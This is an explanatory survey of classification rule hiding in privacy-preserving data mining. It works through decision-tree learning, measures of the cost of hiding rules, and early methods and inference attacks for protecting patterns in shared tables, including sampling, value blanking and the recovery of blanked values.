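# Hiding classification rules by altering training data: methods, accuracy costs and inference attacks

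## What a classifier's rules are and what it means to hide them

Classification rule hiding is a branch of database security for data owners who want to share records without letting the recipients learn certain patterns from them. The owner alters the records before release so that learning programs no longer find those patterns but still find most of the others. Researchers place the subject within privacy-preserving data mining, which also covers protecting the people the records describe.

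The usual example is a credit-card company that agrees to share its approval records with a new home-loan company. Kalyani, Rao and Janakiramaiah (2017) give this example in *Decision Tree Based Data Reconstruction for Privacy Preserving Classification Rule Mining* and credit it to Natwichai, Li and Orlowska (2005), in *Hiding Classification Rules for Data Sharing with Privacy Preservation*. Each record holds an applicant's financial status, experience, gender, salary, age and address, and the outcome of the application. The card company doesn't mind if the home-loan company uses the records to judge which of its own applicants are a bad risk. But the home-loan company could also use them to predict the address instead of the outcome, find the most valuable groups of customers, and send those customers advertisements. The card company wants to share data that are good enough for judging loan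 applications but useless for identifying its most valuable customers.

### From records to rules

A classifier is a program that assigns a record to a class, such as "approved" or "refused", based on the record's other values, called attributes. A learning program builds the classifier from training data, which consists of records whose class the owner already knows. Some classifiers are opaque, but a person can read a decision tree. The tree starts with a single attribute test at the root, and each test has a branch for each possible result. Every path ends at a leaf, which is labeled with a class.

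Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, describes how ID3, a widely used program, builds such a tree. An invented example with ten applications illustrates the method. The company approved six and refused four, and it recorded two attributes for each.

| Employed | Earlier default on a debt | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 5 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 0 | 1 |
| no | no | 1 | 3 |

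ID3 begins with all ten records at the root. If they all had the same class, it would make a leaf and stop. They do not, so it needs a test, and it picks the attribute that removes the most uncertainty about the class. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

Entropy(D) = −Σ p(j) × log₂ p(j)

Here D is the set of records and p(j) is the share of them in class j. Entropy is 0 when every record has the same class and 1 when the records are split evenly between two classes. For six approvals and four refusals, it is −0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.4, or 0.971.

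Now divide the ten by employment. The six employed applicants include five approvals and one refusal, with an entropy of 0.650. The four without a job include one approval and three refusals, with an entropy of 0.811. Information gain is the entropy before the division minus the average entropy after it, with each subset Dᵢ weighted by its size:

Gain(D, A) = Entropy(D) − Σ (|Dᵢ| / |D|) × Entropy(Dᵢ)

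For employment this gives 0.971 − (0.6 × 0.650 + 0.4 × 0.811), or about 0.256 bits. Dividing by earlier default would only separate one refused applicant from the other nine, a gain of 0.144. So ID3 puts employment at the root and then repeats the procedure inside each branch. Among the six employed applicants, earlier default separates the classes perfectly and produces two leaves. The four without a job all have the same value for earlier default, so no test can tell them apart, and the program makes a leaf with the commoner class, "refused". (Most tree-growing programs also prune: they cut back branches that add little accuracy, and might well cut a leaf that rests on one record. The example leaves pruning out.)

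Information gain has a flaw, which is that it favours attributes with many values. Quinlan mentions a medical task in which the program chose the patient's age, in nine ranges, although specialists thought other attributes more relevant. In the extreme case, suppose each application had a serial number. Dividing by serial number puts every record in its own branch and gains the full 0.971 bits, yet it is no help with an eleventh applicant. The later program C4.5, which Quinlan, in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*, sets out briefly, therefore divides the gain by the split information, which is the entropy of the division itself with the classes ignored:

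Split(D, A) = −Σ (|Dᵢ| / |D|) × log₂ (|Dᵢ| / |D|)

Gain ratio(D, A) = Gain(D, A) / Split(D, A)

Employment divides the records six to four, so its split information is 0.971 and its gain ratio 0.264. The serial number has a split information of 3.322 and a gain ratio of 0.292. The correction greatly narrows the serial number's nearly fourfold lead but does not remove it in a table this small, so an analyst would still have to delete the column.

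Dividing by the split information also creates a bias towards very uneven splits. Earlier default, which separates one record from nine, has a gain ratio of 0.308, higher than that of employment. To limit this bias, C4.5 chooses only among attributes with at least average gain. When the candidates are employment and earlier default, the average gain is 0.200, and earlier default is excluded because its gain is lower. An owner who wants to remove a test from the recipient's tree has to work out which test the recipient's program will choose instead, and that choice can depend on a few records.

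For a numeric attribute such as salary, C4.5 sorts the values that occur in the data and tries a threshold midway between each neighbouring pair. If each applicant is a point in a space with one axis for each attribute, then each leaf covers a block of that space, called a decision region. The decision boundary is the surface where the prediction changes from one class to another. In a tree of this kind, the boundary consists of flat pieces, each at right angles to one axis, because each test involves a single attribute. A neural network can have a curved boundary, and it has no paths to read.

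To turn a path into a classification rule, join its tests with "and" and put the leaf's class at the end. The example tree yields three rules:

- If employed and no earlier default, then approved.
- If employed and an earlier default, then refused.
- If not employed, then refused.

Two numbers describe how well a rule fits. Its support is the share of all records that it covers correctly, and its confidence is the share of records meeting its condition that also match its conclusion. The rule about applicants without a job has a support of 3/10 and a confidence of 3/4. The rule that ends in approval has a support of 5/10 and a confidence of 5/5.

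The rules a recipient derives from a decision tree may differ from the tree's paths. *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1987) describes a method that extracts rules from a tree, generalises each one and then refines the whole collection. The resulting rules are usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on new cases. An owner who checks only the paths may therefore miss a shorter rule that reveals the same secret.

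### Records, rules and models

"Privacy" can refer to three different aims here, and a method that achieves one of them may do nothing for the others.

One aim is to protect a person's record, so that nobody can learn a given applicant's salary or find out that the applicant is in the data at all. *State-of-the-art in Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (Verykios, Bertino and colleagues, 2004) and *Data set operations to hide decision tree rules* (Kalles, Verykios and colleagues, 2017) both treat this separately from hiding the knowledge that a program can mine from the data. For example, in 2000 Agrawal and Srikant added noise that disguised individual values but kept the overall distributions recoverable, so that a program could still grow an accurate tree. This protects the applicants but doesn't help the card company, since the rules survive by design. Differential privacy, which formally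 limits how much one person's record can affect a published result, also protects records without hiding rules.

Protecting a rule means hiding a pattern that holds across many records. The rule "if an applicant is employed and has defaulted before, the application is refused" identifies no individual, and removing every name and address from the data would not hide it. An owner could also hide that rule perfectly and still publish everyone's salary.

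The third aim is to prevent model extraction, in which a rival copies a trained model. A rival who rebuilds the card company's classifier gets its predictions for free, even without being able to read any rules in it. The aims overlap for a decision tree, because each path through the tree is a rule and an exact copy contains every path. But a rival may be able to copy a neural network without getting any readable rules.

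Attacks can be grouped in a similar way. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists four privacy attacks on machine-learning systems. Data reconstruction recovers the contents of individual records, and membership inference reveals whether a person's record was in the training data. Model extraction targets the model. Property inference reveals a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the proportion of applicants who had defaulted, and is the closest of the four to discovering a hidden rule.

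The risk to a rule also depends on what the adversary can access. In the example, the adversary is the home-loan company, an ordinary business partner. If it receives the released data, it can run any learning program on it, as many times as it likes, with any attribute as the class. If the card company keeps its data and model and only answers queries, the home-loan company sees one prediction at a time, but it can choose which applicants to ask about and so trace the decision boundary point by point. If it receives the model itself, it can read the rules directly from a tree or inspect the internal numbers of a neural network. Altering the data protects a rule against queries or inspection only if the owner also trains the model on the altered data.

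### Hiding a rule and measuring the result

In the standard procedure, the owner runs a learning program on the original data D and reviews the rules it finds. As described in *A Reconstruction-based Algorithm for Classification Rules Hiding* (Natwichai, Li and Orlowska, 2006), the owner marks the sensitive rules, which others should not learn, and the rest are harmless. The owner then produces sanitised data D′. Ideally, a learning program run on D′ would find every harmless rule, none of the sensitive ones, and nothing new.

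Suppose the card company wants to hide the rule "if employed and an earlier default, then refused", because it reveals how the company treats a past default. Kalles and colleagues point out that merging the two leaves under "employed" into one does not hide the rule if the company also releases the data, because the recipient can grow the original tree again from the unchanged records. Deleting the records at that rule's leaf changes the data, but it may also restructure distant parts of the tree.

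In the small example, altering one value is enough to hide the sensitive rule. If the company records the one applicant with an earlier default as having none, the attribute is the same for all ten applicants and no program can split on it. The tree shrinks to two rules: "if employed, then approved" and "if not employed, then refused". The change also removes the harmless rule "if employed and no earlier default, then approved", because it depended on the same test as the sensitive one. Kalles and colleagues describe the same side effect in their introductory tree, where hiding one leaf means suppressing the test above it and losing the sibling leaf too.

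Five measures describe what such a change achieves and what it costs. The last column applies them to the ten applications.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding failure | sensitive rules found in D′ ÷ sensitive rules found in D | 0/1 = 0% |
| Miss cost (lost rules) | (harmless rules found in D − harmless rules still found in D′) ÷ harmless rules found in D | (2 − 1)/2 = 50% |
| Ghost rules | (rules found in D′ − rules found in both D and D′) ÷ rules found in D′ | (2 − 1)/2 = 50% |
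| Accuracy | correct predictions ÷ all predictions | 90% before, 80% after |
| Kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0.80 before, 0.58 after |

Oliveira and Zaïane defined the first three measures in *Privacy Preserving Frequent Itemset Mining* (2002) for combinations of items often bought together. Kalyani and colleagues use them for classification rules, but their printed miss-cost formula divides by the number of harmless rules in the rebuilt data, where the earlier definition uses the number in the original data. The result can exceed 100 per cent and is undefined if no harmless rule survives. Their reported percentages fit the earlier definition. For example, in one test on congressional voting records, they report the loss of one harmless rule out of five as 20 per cent. The table uses Oliveira and Zaïane's definition.

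Reducing hiding failure (the share of restricted patterns that can still be found) usually increases miss cost (the share of legitimate patterns hidden along with them). When Oliveira and Zaïane set their four algorithms to hide every restricted pattern in a synthetic collection of 100,000 purchases, the algorithms also hid between 44 and 90 per cent of the legitimate patterns.

The counts are also crude. The formula classes "If employed, then approved" as a ghost rule, though it is only a shortened form of an original rule. Losing one rule also raises the miss cost far more in a small tree than in a large one. On a diabetes data set, Kalyani and colleagues report a miss cost of 50 per cent for a program that had found three rules and 5.3 per cent for one that had found twenty, though each had lost exactly one rule.

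Accuracy avoids this problem but can make a useless classifier look good. A program that approved all ten applicants would be right six times out of ten. The kappa statistic corrects for agreement expected by chance and would give that program a score of 0. The chance agreement is the share of records that the classifier puts in each class times the share that truly belong there, summed over the classes. The original tree predicts five approvals and five refusals against a true six and four, so the chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.80. After the alteration, the chance agreement is 0.52 and kappa falls to 0.58.

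Both figures for the example come from the same ten records used to build the tree, which makes them look better than they should. A fair test uses records that were not used to build the tree. Quinlan ran such a test on 715 chess positions, and trees built from a random 20 per cent of them correctly classified over 84 per cent of the rest.

Quinlan also measured the effect of random changes to values, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost when data are altered without any aim. The task had 551 objects and 39 two-valued attributes. With a noise level of 5 per cent in every attribute, the error rate was 11.9 per cent. The same level of noise in the class labels alone gave 2.6 per cent, and in the most sensitive attribute alone 1.3 per cent. Part of that error arose because the test objects were also noisy, so the figures probably overstate the harm to someone who applies a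 tree built from sanitised data to clean records. Even so, they suggest why rule-hiding methods alter carefully selected records instead of the whole table.

A hiding failure of zero holds only for the particular learning program used in the test. Kalyani and colleagues, for instance, ran the same program on the original and the rebuilt data each time. Verykios and colleagues warn that a method that defeats one mining technique may not defeat another, and they propose testing sanitised data against techniques that the method's designers did not have in mind. The recipient may also predict a different attribute. The credit-card company worried about a home-loan company that predicts addresses, but a list of rules that predict approval contains none that predict an address. To be safe, the card company would have to repeat the hiding process for every attribute that the recipient might choose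 as the class.

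## Data mining as a threat to database secrets, 1996 to 2003

Database specialists already called this threat the inference problem: a user, such as the home-loan company, could work out secret data from data that the owner, here the card company, was willing to release. Until the mid-1990s, most research on the problem dealt with deductions that were certain to be correct. If only one secret type of aircraft uses a certain part, an order for that part from an air base proves that the aircraft is there. Data mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections of records, finds connections that support only probable conclusions. If the aircraft burns a lot of fuel, for example, a base with unusually large fuel orders probably has one.

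### Open records, hidden generalisations

Clifton and Marks (1996), in *Security and Privacy Implications of Data Mining*, were among the first to treat these looser connections as a security problem. They pointed out that a rule with a confidence of 25 per cent could damage a business, yet the existing checks would let it through because it is not strictly true. They wanted users to be able to look up individual records but not to generalise from them. A census office has the opposite aim, since it publishes totals and averages but keeps each person's answers secret.

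In the main example, a supermarket chain gives a paper company access to its sales records in return for lower prices. The company is supposed to use the records to plan production, but it also discovers that people who buy skimmed milk tend to buy a rival's paper. It then offers a discount on skimmed milk to anyone who buys its own products. The rival loses sales and has to raise its prices, and the supermarket gets a worse deal at the next negotiation, although no shopper's privacy has suffered.

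Besides the obvious remedy of restricting access to part of the data, Clifton and Marks proposed altering it. The owner could put selective errors into the released copy, within a stated limit, leave carefully chosen entries out of date, or add spurious data that produce false rules to hide the real ones. The spurious data have to be hard to recognise, since a recipient who can pick them out can delete them. For a telephone directory, Clifton and Marks suggested assigning numbers at random. If a company assigns them in order of office location, a competitor can use the numbers to guess who works together. Random assignment removes this pattern without harming anyone who wants to make a call.

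To find out what needs protecting, the owner can mine its own data for rules that predict sensitive attributes from public ones. For example, the supermarket might remove brands from its records and release only product types. But if the paper company knows that its rival dominates one product type, it can infer the brand in those records. The supermarket would discover this if it mined the data before releasing it.

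Clifton and Marks tested none of these proposals. They also called for lower bounds on how hard mining is, so that an owner could tell whether a given release was safe. Clifton himself went on to study that question.

### Releasing too few records to learn from

*Protecting Against Data Mining Through Samples* (Clifton 2000), first presented at a workshop in 1999, considers a data owner who does not know which rules a recipient will look for. Such an owner can't alter the records that support a sensitive rule, but can release so few records that the recipient can't put much trust in any rule learned from them.

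His example uses eleven supply orders from five air bases. An analyst knows that bases X and Y have the secret aircraft and wants to know whether base SB has it too.

| Base | All 11 orders: fuel / food | Sample of 8 orders: fuel / food |
|---|---|---|
| SB | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| X | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Y | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| A | 1 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| B | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |

In the full data, only SB, X and Y order nothing but fuel. The analyst looks for something else that X and Y have in common, thinks of the aircraft, and suspects SB. In the sample, Y is missing and A appears to order only fuel, so the analyst looks for something that A and X share, and the aircraft does not fit. By the measures in the previous section, the sample has lost one rule and gained a ghost rule. But Clifton conceded that a different sample of eight orders might have made the real pattern clearer. He needed a result about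 samples of a given size, regardless of which records they contain.

He found one in statistical learning theory. Let L_C be the error rate of the best classifier of the type the analyst uses, and L_n the error rate of the one learned from n random records. The difference, L_n − L_C, is the estimation error, and the owner can increase it by making n smaller. The owner chooses an amount of error, ε, and a probability, δ. The sample complexity N(ε, δ) is the smallest n that guarantees, for every distribution of the data, that the estimation error reaches ε with probability at most δ. With fewer records, the guarantee fails for at least one distribution.

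The answer depends on how flexible the classifier is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, V: the largest number of cases that classifiers of the given type can label in every possible combination. For a list of rules with a yes-or-no conclusion, Clifton takes V to be the number of distinct conditions. If some classifier of the type is perfect, then for δ below 1/10 and ε below 1/2 the longer journal version, *Using Sample Size to Limit Exposure to Data Mining* (2000), proves that

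N(ε, δ) > (V − 1) / 12ε

The proof constructs data on which every learner does poorly. The data contain V kinds of case that the classifier can tell apart. V − 1 of these are rare, with probability 1/n each, and the remaining kind takes up the rest. A coin toss decides the class of each rare kind. In n random records, any given rare kind is missing with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is more than a third once n is at least 6. So on average more than (V − 1)/3 rare kinds are missing, and a standard inequality shows that at least (V − 1)/6 are missing with probability at least 1/10. The learner can only guess the class of a missing kind, and half its guesses are wrong. Its error is then at least (V − 1)/6 × 1/n × 1/2, which is (V − 1)/(12n). Setting this equal to ε gives the bound.

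Clifton applied the formula to an analyst who tries to recognise bases with the aircraft from a year of orders. One "record" is therefore everything that one base ordered in one year, or 24 rows by his count. With ε at 0.4, the permitted sample varies enormously with the way the analyst describes a year. (The middle row applies the formula to a case for which Clifton counted the conditions but gave no sample size.)

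| Description of a base's year | V | Base-years the owner may release |
|---|---|---|
| exact number of fuel and of food orders in every month | 9¹², about 282 billion | over 58 billion |
| total fuel orders and total food orders | 576 | 119 |
| mostly fuel, balanced or mostly food, with a high or low total | 6 | 1 |

An analyst who uses exact monthly counts will almost never see the same pattern twice, so the owner could release almost anything. A sensible analyst would use the six broad patterns, and then the owner may release only one base-year. The 1999 version, (V − 1)/4ε, would have allowed three. The proof requires n to be at least V − 1, and none of the rows meets that condition, but the last row is easy to check directly. If the six patterns are equally common, the analyst learns one of them from one base-year and guesses the other five, for an average error of 5/12, or about 42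 per cent.

Six crude patterns are unlikely to classify every base correctly, so Clifton used a second bound for the case where even the best classifier has an error rate L:

N(ε, δ) ≥ (L / 4ε²) × ln(1 / 4δ), for ε ≤ L ≤ 1/4

Suppose the best simple classifier is right 75 per cent of the time (L = 0.25), and the owner wants a 15 per cent chance (δ = 0.15) that the analyst does at least 10 points worse (ε = 0.1), which means no better than 65 per cent. The bound is then 3.2, so the owner may release three base-years, or 72 rows. Clifton estimated that safe samples generally contain tens or hundreds of rows.

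This bound gives much weaker protection than it may appear to. It shows only that a difficult distribution exists, and the owner's data may be easy. In Clifton's own extreme example, every record has the same class, and the analyst will probably guess the rule from one record. Even on the difficult distribution, an analyst with a 15 per cent chance of failure could still have an 85 per cent chance of success. Clifton hoped that analysts who knew their results might be wrong would not bother to check them. This might deter a marketing department, but an intelligence service that can easily check its suspicion about one air base has good reason to try.

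The argument also assumes a random sample. A user who chooses which records to request can pick informative ones, and a user who collects several small samples effectively has one large sample. Limiting the sample size also hides every rule, including those the owner wanted to share. A sample too small to reveal the aircraft is also too small to predict how much fuel the bases will need. Clifton therefore recommended the method for narrower purposes, such as giving realistic test data to a programmer without security clearance, or judging the damage after part of a database has leaked. An advantage for those purposes is that the owner can publish the method, because knowing how the owner chose the sample size doesn't help anyone learn from the sample.

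### Withholding the values behind an inference

An owner that knows what it wants to hide can be more selective. *Parsimonious Downgrading and Decision Trees Applied to the Inference Problem* (Chang and Moskowitz, 1998), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, addresses "downgrading", the release of formerly secret data to users with a lower clearance. The owner first works out what the recipient could infer and then withholds a few more values to prevent those inferences.

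They adapted a textbook example about sunburn. The owner releases everything in this table except Tony's result, which is "burned".

| Person | Hair | Lotion | Height | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary | blonde | no | average | light | burned |
| Tipper | blonde | no | short | average | burned |
| Janet | blonde | yes | tall | average | not burned |
| Paula | blonde | yes | short | light | not burned |
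| Newt | red | no | average | heavy | burned |
| Al | brown | no | average | heavy | not burned |
| Ken | brown | no | tall | heavy | not burned |
| Bill | brown | yes | short | average | not burned |
| Tony | blonde | no | average | heavy | ? |

The recipient grows a decision tree from the eight complete rows. At each step it picks the attribute with the highest information gain, which is the one that leaves the lowest average entropy (called conditional entropy). For hair, the four blondes are split two and two, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, while the three brown-haired people and the one redhead form groups with an entropy of 0. The average is 4/8 × 1, or 0.5. The average is 0.61 for lotion, 0.69 for height and 0.94 for weight, so hair goes at the root. Among the blondes, lotion separates the results perfectly, with a conditional entropy of 0. One of the resulting rules is "if blonde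 and no lotion, then burned". Tony is blonde and used no lotion, so the recipient infers that he was burned.

To block this, Chang and Moskowitz suggest withholding the lotion values of Hillary and Tipper, the two records that support the rule. The recipient can then no longer derive the rule but can still infer that Tony burned. Without those two values, the best remaining test among the blondes is height. Hillary is the only blonde of average height in the eight rows, and she burned. Tony is also of average height, so the new tree again predicts that he burned. This prediction is correct, but it deserves little confidence because it rests on a single person.

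If the recipient badly needs Hillary's lotion value, the owner might withhold only Tipper's. The recipient could then discard Tipper's row and still find the original rule, now supported by one record instead of two. Or it could keep the row and assign a probability, q, that Tipper used no lotion. The conditional entropy of lotion among the blondes then ranges from 0 when q is 1 to 0.69 when q is 0, while that of height stays at 0.5. Lotion remains the better test as long as q is above about 0.41. Chang and Moskowitz estimate q from the other three blondes, one of whom used no lotion. With a uniform prior, which in effect adds one imaginary person to each group, this gives (1 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.4. At that value height is slightly better, with an entropy of 0.500 against 0.507 for lotion, so withholding one value changes the rules, though they still classify Tony as burned.

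Withholding a value can also make the data less useful to the recipient. Chang and Moskowitz describe this trade-off with two functions, where L(D) measures the secrets that a released data set D leaks and U(D) measures its usefulness. Releasing more data can't lower either. If D′ is what remains after the owner withholds some values, the owner compares the reduction in leakage, L(D) − L(D′), with the loss of usefulness, U(D) − U(D′). The owner sets a maximum for leakage and a minimum for usefulness, but there may be no version of the data that satisfies both. Both functions can change over time. For example, a value that is vital to the recipient today may be worthless next month.

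They did not say how to calculate either function. To measure leakage, they suggested the conditional entropy of the result given all the attributes in the tree, which they called the temperature of the data. In the eight complete rows, hair and lotion together determine the result, so the temperature is 0. Withholding Tipper's lotion value, with q at 0.4, raises it to about 0.25 bits. A higher temperature should mean less reliable rules in general, which matters if the owner fears what the recipient may later infer about people who are not yet in the table. They presented this as unfinished work and had not decided how to convert a rise in temperature into a loss of confidence in a particular rule.

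Moskowitz and Chang (2000), in *A Decision Theoretical Based System for Information Downgrading*, then built a prototype called the Rational Downgrader. It runs C4.5 on the public rows, applies the resulting rules to the private rows, and blanks more public values if the rules predict too well. They tested it on a larger sunburn table with 19 public rows, 9 private rows and three possible results. C4.5 found five rules, which correctly predicted eight of the nine private results. After the system blanked five values, the rules predicted only four correctly. A recipient could also get four right by assigning all nine people one of the two most common results, each of which occurs four times.

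Five values were enough because of which ones were chosen. Two were lotion values, from the only two records behind one rule, and three were the hair colours of the only three brown-haired people. Six records supported the rule about red hair, so blanking five of them would have used the whole allowance without removing the rule. Moskowitz and Chang state that no other choice of five does more damage, although they did not check all of the roughly 120,000 possibilities. Protecting a real table this way, with thousands of records behind each rule, would require blanking far more values.

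### Checking every description a learner could use

The sunburn calculations assume that the recipient uses a particular tree-growing program. Johnsten and Raghavan (2000), in *Impact of Decision-Region Based Classification Mining Algorithms on Database Security*, wanted one test that covers many programs. They defined a group of learners, which they call decision-region based, by two properties. The owner must be able to list in advance every description that the learner might use to classify a given record, such as "fuel injection and 4 cylinders". And the learner's confidence in a class must depend only on how the classes are distributed among the training records that match the description. Decision trees are the standard example.

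Their example is a car company's table of 17 models, with five technical attributes and a mileage class of low, medium or high. Three models are not yet in production, and the company hides their mileage from junior engineers. But a junior engineer can run C4.5 on the other 14. One of the rules it produces is "if two-barrel carburettor and 4 cylinders, then high mileage". The unreleased model T15 fits this description, and its mileage is high. Model T17 fits it too, but its mileage is medium, so an engineer who used the rule would get that one wrong.

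The owner measures the risk from a description by calculating the share of matching visible records in each class. Five visible cars have electronic fuel injection ("efi") and 4 cylinders. None has low mileage, three have medium and two have high, so the shares are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Johnsten and Raghavan propose four policies for deciding whether such a result is safe. The table applies them, with a threshold ε of 0.5, to a hidden car that fits this description and whose true mileage is high.

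| Policy | The description is safe if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum threshold | every class has a share below ε | fails: medium has 0.6 |
| Maximum range | the largest share minus the smallest is below ε | fails: 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 |
| Protected threshold | the true class has a share below ε | passes: high has 0.4 |
| Protected rank | the true class does not rank within a forbidden range, here first place only | passes: high ranks second |

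The maximum-threshold and maximum-range policies ignore the true class. The two "protected" policies take it into account, which makes them easier to satisfy but can also reveal information about it. Johnsten and Raghavan note that a recipient who knows that the true class never ranks first can rule out the top class and must then guess among the others. In this example, the engineer would rule out medium, notice that no such car has low mileage, and conclude that the mileage is high.

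A car with n visible attributes fits 2ⁿ − 1 descriptions, one for each combination of one or more attributes, and the owner cannot know which of them the recipient's program will use. The Orthogonal Boundary algorithm works through them, starting with single attributes, then pairs, then threes and so on. Two shortcuts reduce the work. If no record matching a description has the true class, the algorithm skips every longer description that contains it, because no record matching those can have the true class either. If a description is unsafe, the algorithm blanks one of its values in the hidden car's record so that the description no longer applies, which also rules out every longer description that uses that value.

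Model T15, for example, is a pre-production car with a two-barrel carburettor, 4 cylinders, high power and an automatic transmission. Applying the protected-threshold policy with ε at 0.45 to the 14 visible cars gives these figures.

| Description of T15 | Visible cars that match | With high mileage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-barrel carburettor | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 cylinders | 8 | 5 | 0.63 |
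| high power | 8 | 3 | 0.38 |
| automatic transmission | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| pre-production | 0 | 0 | – |

Carburettor and cylinders are both above the threshold, so the algorithm blanks both values for T15. No visible car is in pre-production, so the algorithm skips every combination that includes this attribute. That leaves one pair to check, high power with automatic transmission. One of the four cars that match this pair has high mileage, and a share of 0.25 is safe. The algorithm has examined six of the 31 possible descriptions.

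T15's record loses two technical values in addition to its mileage. The other cars' records are unchanged, and anyone can still learn the rule that 4-cylinder cars with a two-barrel carburettor have high mileage. Johnsten and Raghavan protect one value in one record against that rule, which is closer to the previous section's aim of protecting records than to its aim of hiding rules.

Blanking values also weakens the theory a little. When C4.5 reaches a blank, it sends the record down several branches and combines the results, so it no longer relies on one description from the owner's list. Johnsten and Raghavan therefore tested whether a threshold on each description would keep the true class out of first place in C4.5's final ranking. They generated four artificial tables, each with 5,000 records and five classes, and added 21 records with a hidden class. They protected each record at thresholds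 from 0.9 down to 0.1 and then had C4.5 rank the five classes, once with trees grown by information gain and once with trees grown by gain ratio.

Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4 protected 19 of the 21 records against both kinds of tree. The true class of these records never ranked first, and its average rank was between 3.3 and 3.5. Without protection, the average was 2.0 for gain-ratio trees and 2.7 for information-gain trees. Johnsten and Raghavan recommend a threshold of about 0.45. At the stricter thresholds of 0.3 and 0.1, the true class came first again for some records, probably because so many blanks leave C4.5 with only the general tendencies of the table, which sometimes indicate the right class.

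In the other two cases the true class ranked first at every threshold, and Johnsten and Raghavan's only remedy was to hide the whole record. The method therefore succeeded in at most 19 of the 21 cases, with a threshold chosen after the results were known. The check on descriptions applies to any program in the group of learners, but the evidence that passing it keeps the true class out of first place comes only from C4.5.

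### Restoring the hidden values

All of these methods except Clifton's small samples leave visible gaps in the released table. The owner blanks a value because it helps to predict a secret, and a recipient who knows this can try to predict the blanked value and then use it to predict the secret. Chang showed in two short papers from the Naval Research Laboratory that this can work.

By 2003, Chang was dealing with secret values scattered over many columns. *Statistical Sensitive Data Protection and Inference Prevention with Decision Tree Methods* (Chang, 2003) treats each attribute in turn as the class and measures how well a decision tree predicts its secret values from the rest of the table. The owner starts with the attribute most at risk. Risk is the share of an attribute's secret values that the tree predicts correctly, multiplied by that attribute's share of all the secret values in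 the table. The owner then blanks other values until the predictions fail or the loss to the recipient reaches an agreed limit.

In Chang's small example from a database of submarines, the diesel rating of the Santa Cruz and the range of the Preveze are secret. The Santa Cruz matches the Foxtrot in range and depth, so a recipient can conclude that its diesel rating is also "medium". The Preveze matches the Agosta in diesel rating and depth, which reveals its "short" range. The owner therefore also blanks the range of the Santa Cruz and the diesel rating of the Preveze. Chang calculates that this lowers the probability of each secret value from 1 to 0.33, an even chance among three possibilities. But the table still shows that both submarines have a medium depth, and the only others of medium depth among the five he prints are the Foxtrot and the Agosta. A recipient who uses this can rule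 out the third possibility and raise the probability to 0.5.

Voting records from the US Congress show the same weakness in real data. The secret is the party of certain members, and the best predictor of party is the vote on freezing physicians' fees. Chang and Tracy (2002), in *Multi-Dimensional Inference and Confidential Data Protection with Decision Tree Methods*, had found that in a table with 20 confidential values, blanking 11 others raised the error rate in predicting the confidential ones from 5.26 to 57.90 per cent. Their program chose each value to blank by testing the effect of blanking each one that remained. A faster method, which examines only the most exposed part of the decision tree, chose nine of the same values.

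The restoration attack undoes this protection in four steps:

1. The recipient works out which attribute the owner has probably blanked. The root of a decision tree is the attribute that tells most about the class, so it is the likeliest target. For party, that is the physician-fee vote.
2. The recipient makes this attribute the new class and grows a tree from the members whose physician-fee vote is still visible. The best predictor turns out to be the vote on aid to El Salvador.
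3. It runs the members with a blank through the new tree, which fills in their physician-fee votes.
4. It puts the restored votes back into the table and predicts party with the original tree.

Errors in the third step carry over to the fourth, but they need not reduce its accuracy much. Suppose the recipient restores 90 per cent of the votes correctly and the physician-fee vote indicates the right party 95 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the recipient gets the party right in 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 of cases, or 86 per cent. The attack requires no information from outside the table, unlike later attacks that rely on the attacker's own knowledge.

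Chang proposed treating every blanked value as a new secret and repeating the process. Once the physician-fee votes are secret, the owner has to blank the El Salvador votes that reveal them, then look for whatever reveals those, and continue until the risk of restoration falls below a set threshold. Chang and Tracy call this the ramification problem. Each round removes more data, and the owner may reach the agreed limit on lost usefulness before the secret is safe. Votes in Congress are a hard case because members of a party tend to vote together, so almost every column gives some indication of party.

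Neither paper reports what share of the blanked votes the attack restored, or how many rounds of hiding it took to stop it, so the size of the problem on the voting data is unknown. The problem is not limited to that data, because fields in real records tend to be correlated. Aggarwal, Pei and Zhang (2006) also reject simply hiding the sensitive fields for this reason in *On Privacy Preservation against Adversarial Data Mining*. Chang and Tracy suspected that blanking might not be the best way to alter data, and planned to try replacing values with false ones. Unlike a blank, a false value does not show the recipient which entries were altered, but the recipient can no longer trust any single entry in the table.

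## Lowering support, suppressing values and rebuilding data, 1999 to 2017

While Chang and Moskowitz were blanking values, other researchers had begun to replace true values with false ones. They wanted to hide a simpler kind of pattern, the association rule, which links things that tend to occur together, as in "if a shopper buys bread and cheese, the shopper also buys wine". Any item can be the conclusion of an association rule, whereas the conclusion of a classification rule is always a class. A program that looks for association rules lists every rule whose support and confidence reach two thresholds that the user sets, so the data's owner can hide a rule by lowering either number below its threshold. It is hard to do this without hiding harmless rules too.

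### Why the least damaging change is hard to find

In *Disclosure Limitation of Sensitive Rules*, first presented in 1999, Atallah, Bertino and colleagues (2000) worked with sets of items instead of rules. A rule can't reach the support threshold unless the set of all its items does, so hiding the set also hides the rule. The owner of a purchase database lists the frequent sets to hide and the frequent sets to keep, and may delete items from any purchase. The deletions must bring every set on the first list below the threshold, and should bring down as few as possible on the second.

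They proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their proof starts from another NP-hard problem, Hitting Set, in which the task is to find the smallest group of elements that includes at least one from each of a collection of small sets. Hitting Set is NP-hard even when every set has only two elements.

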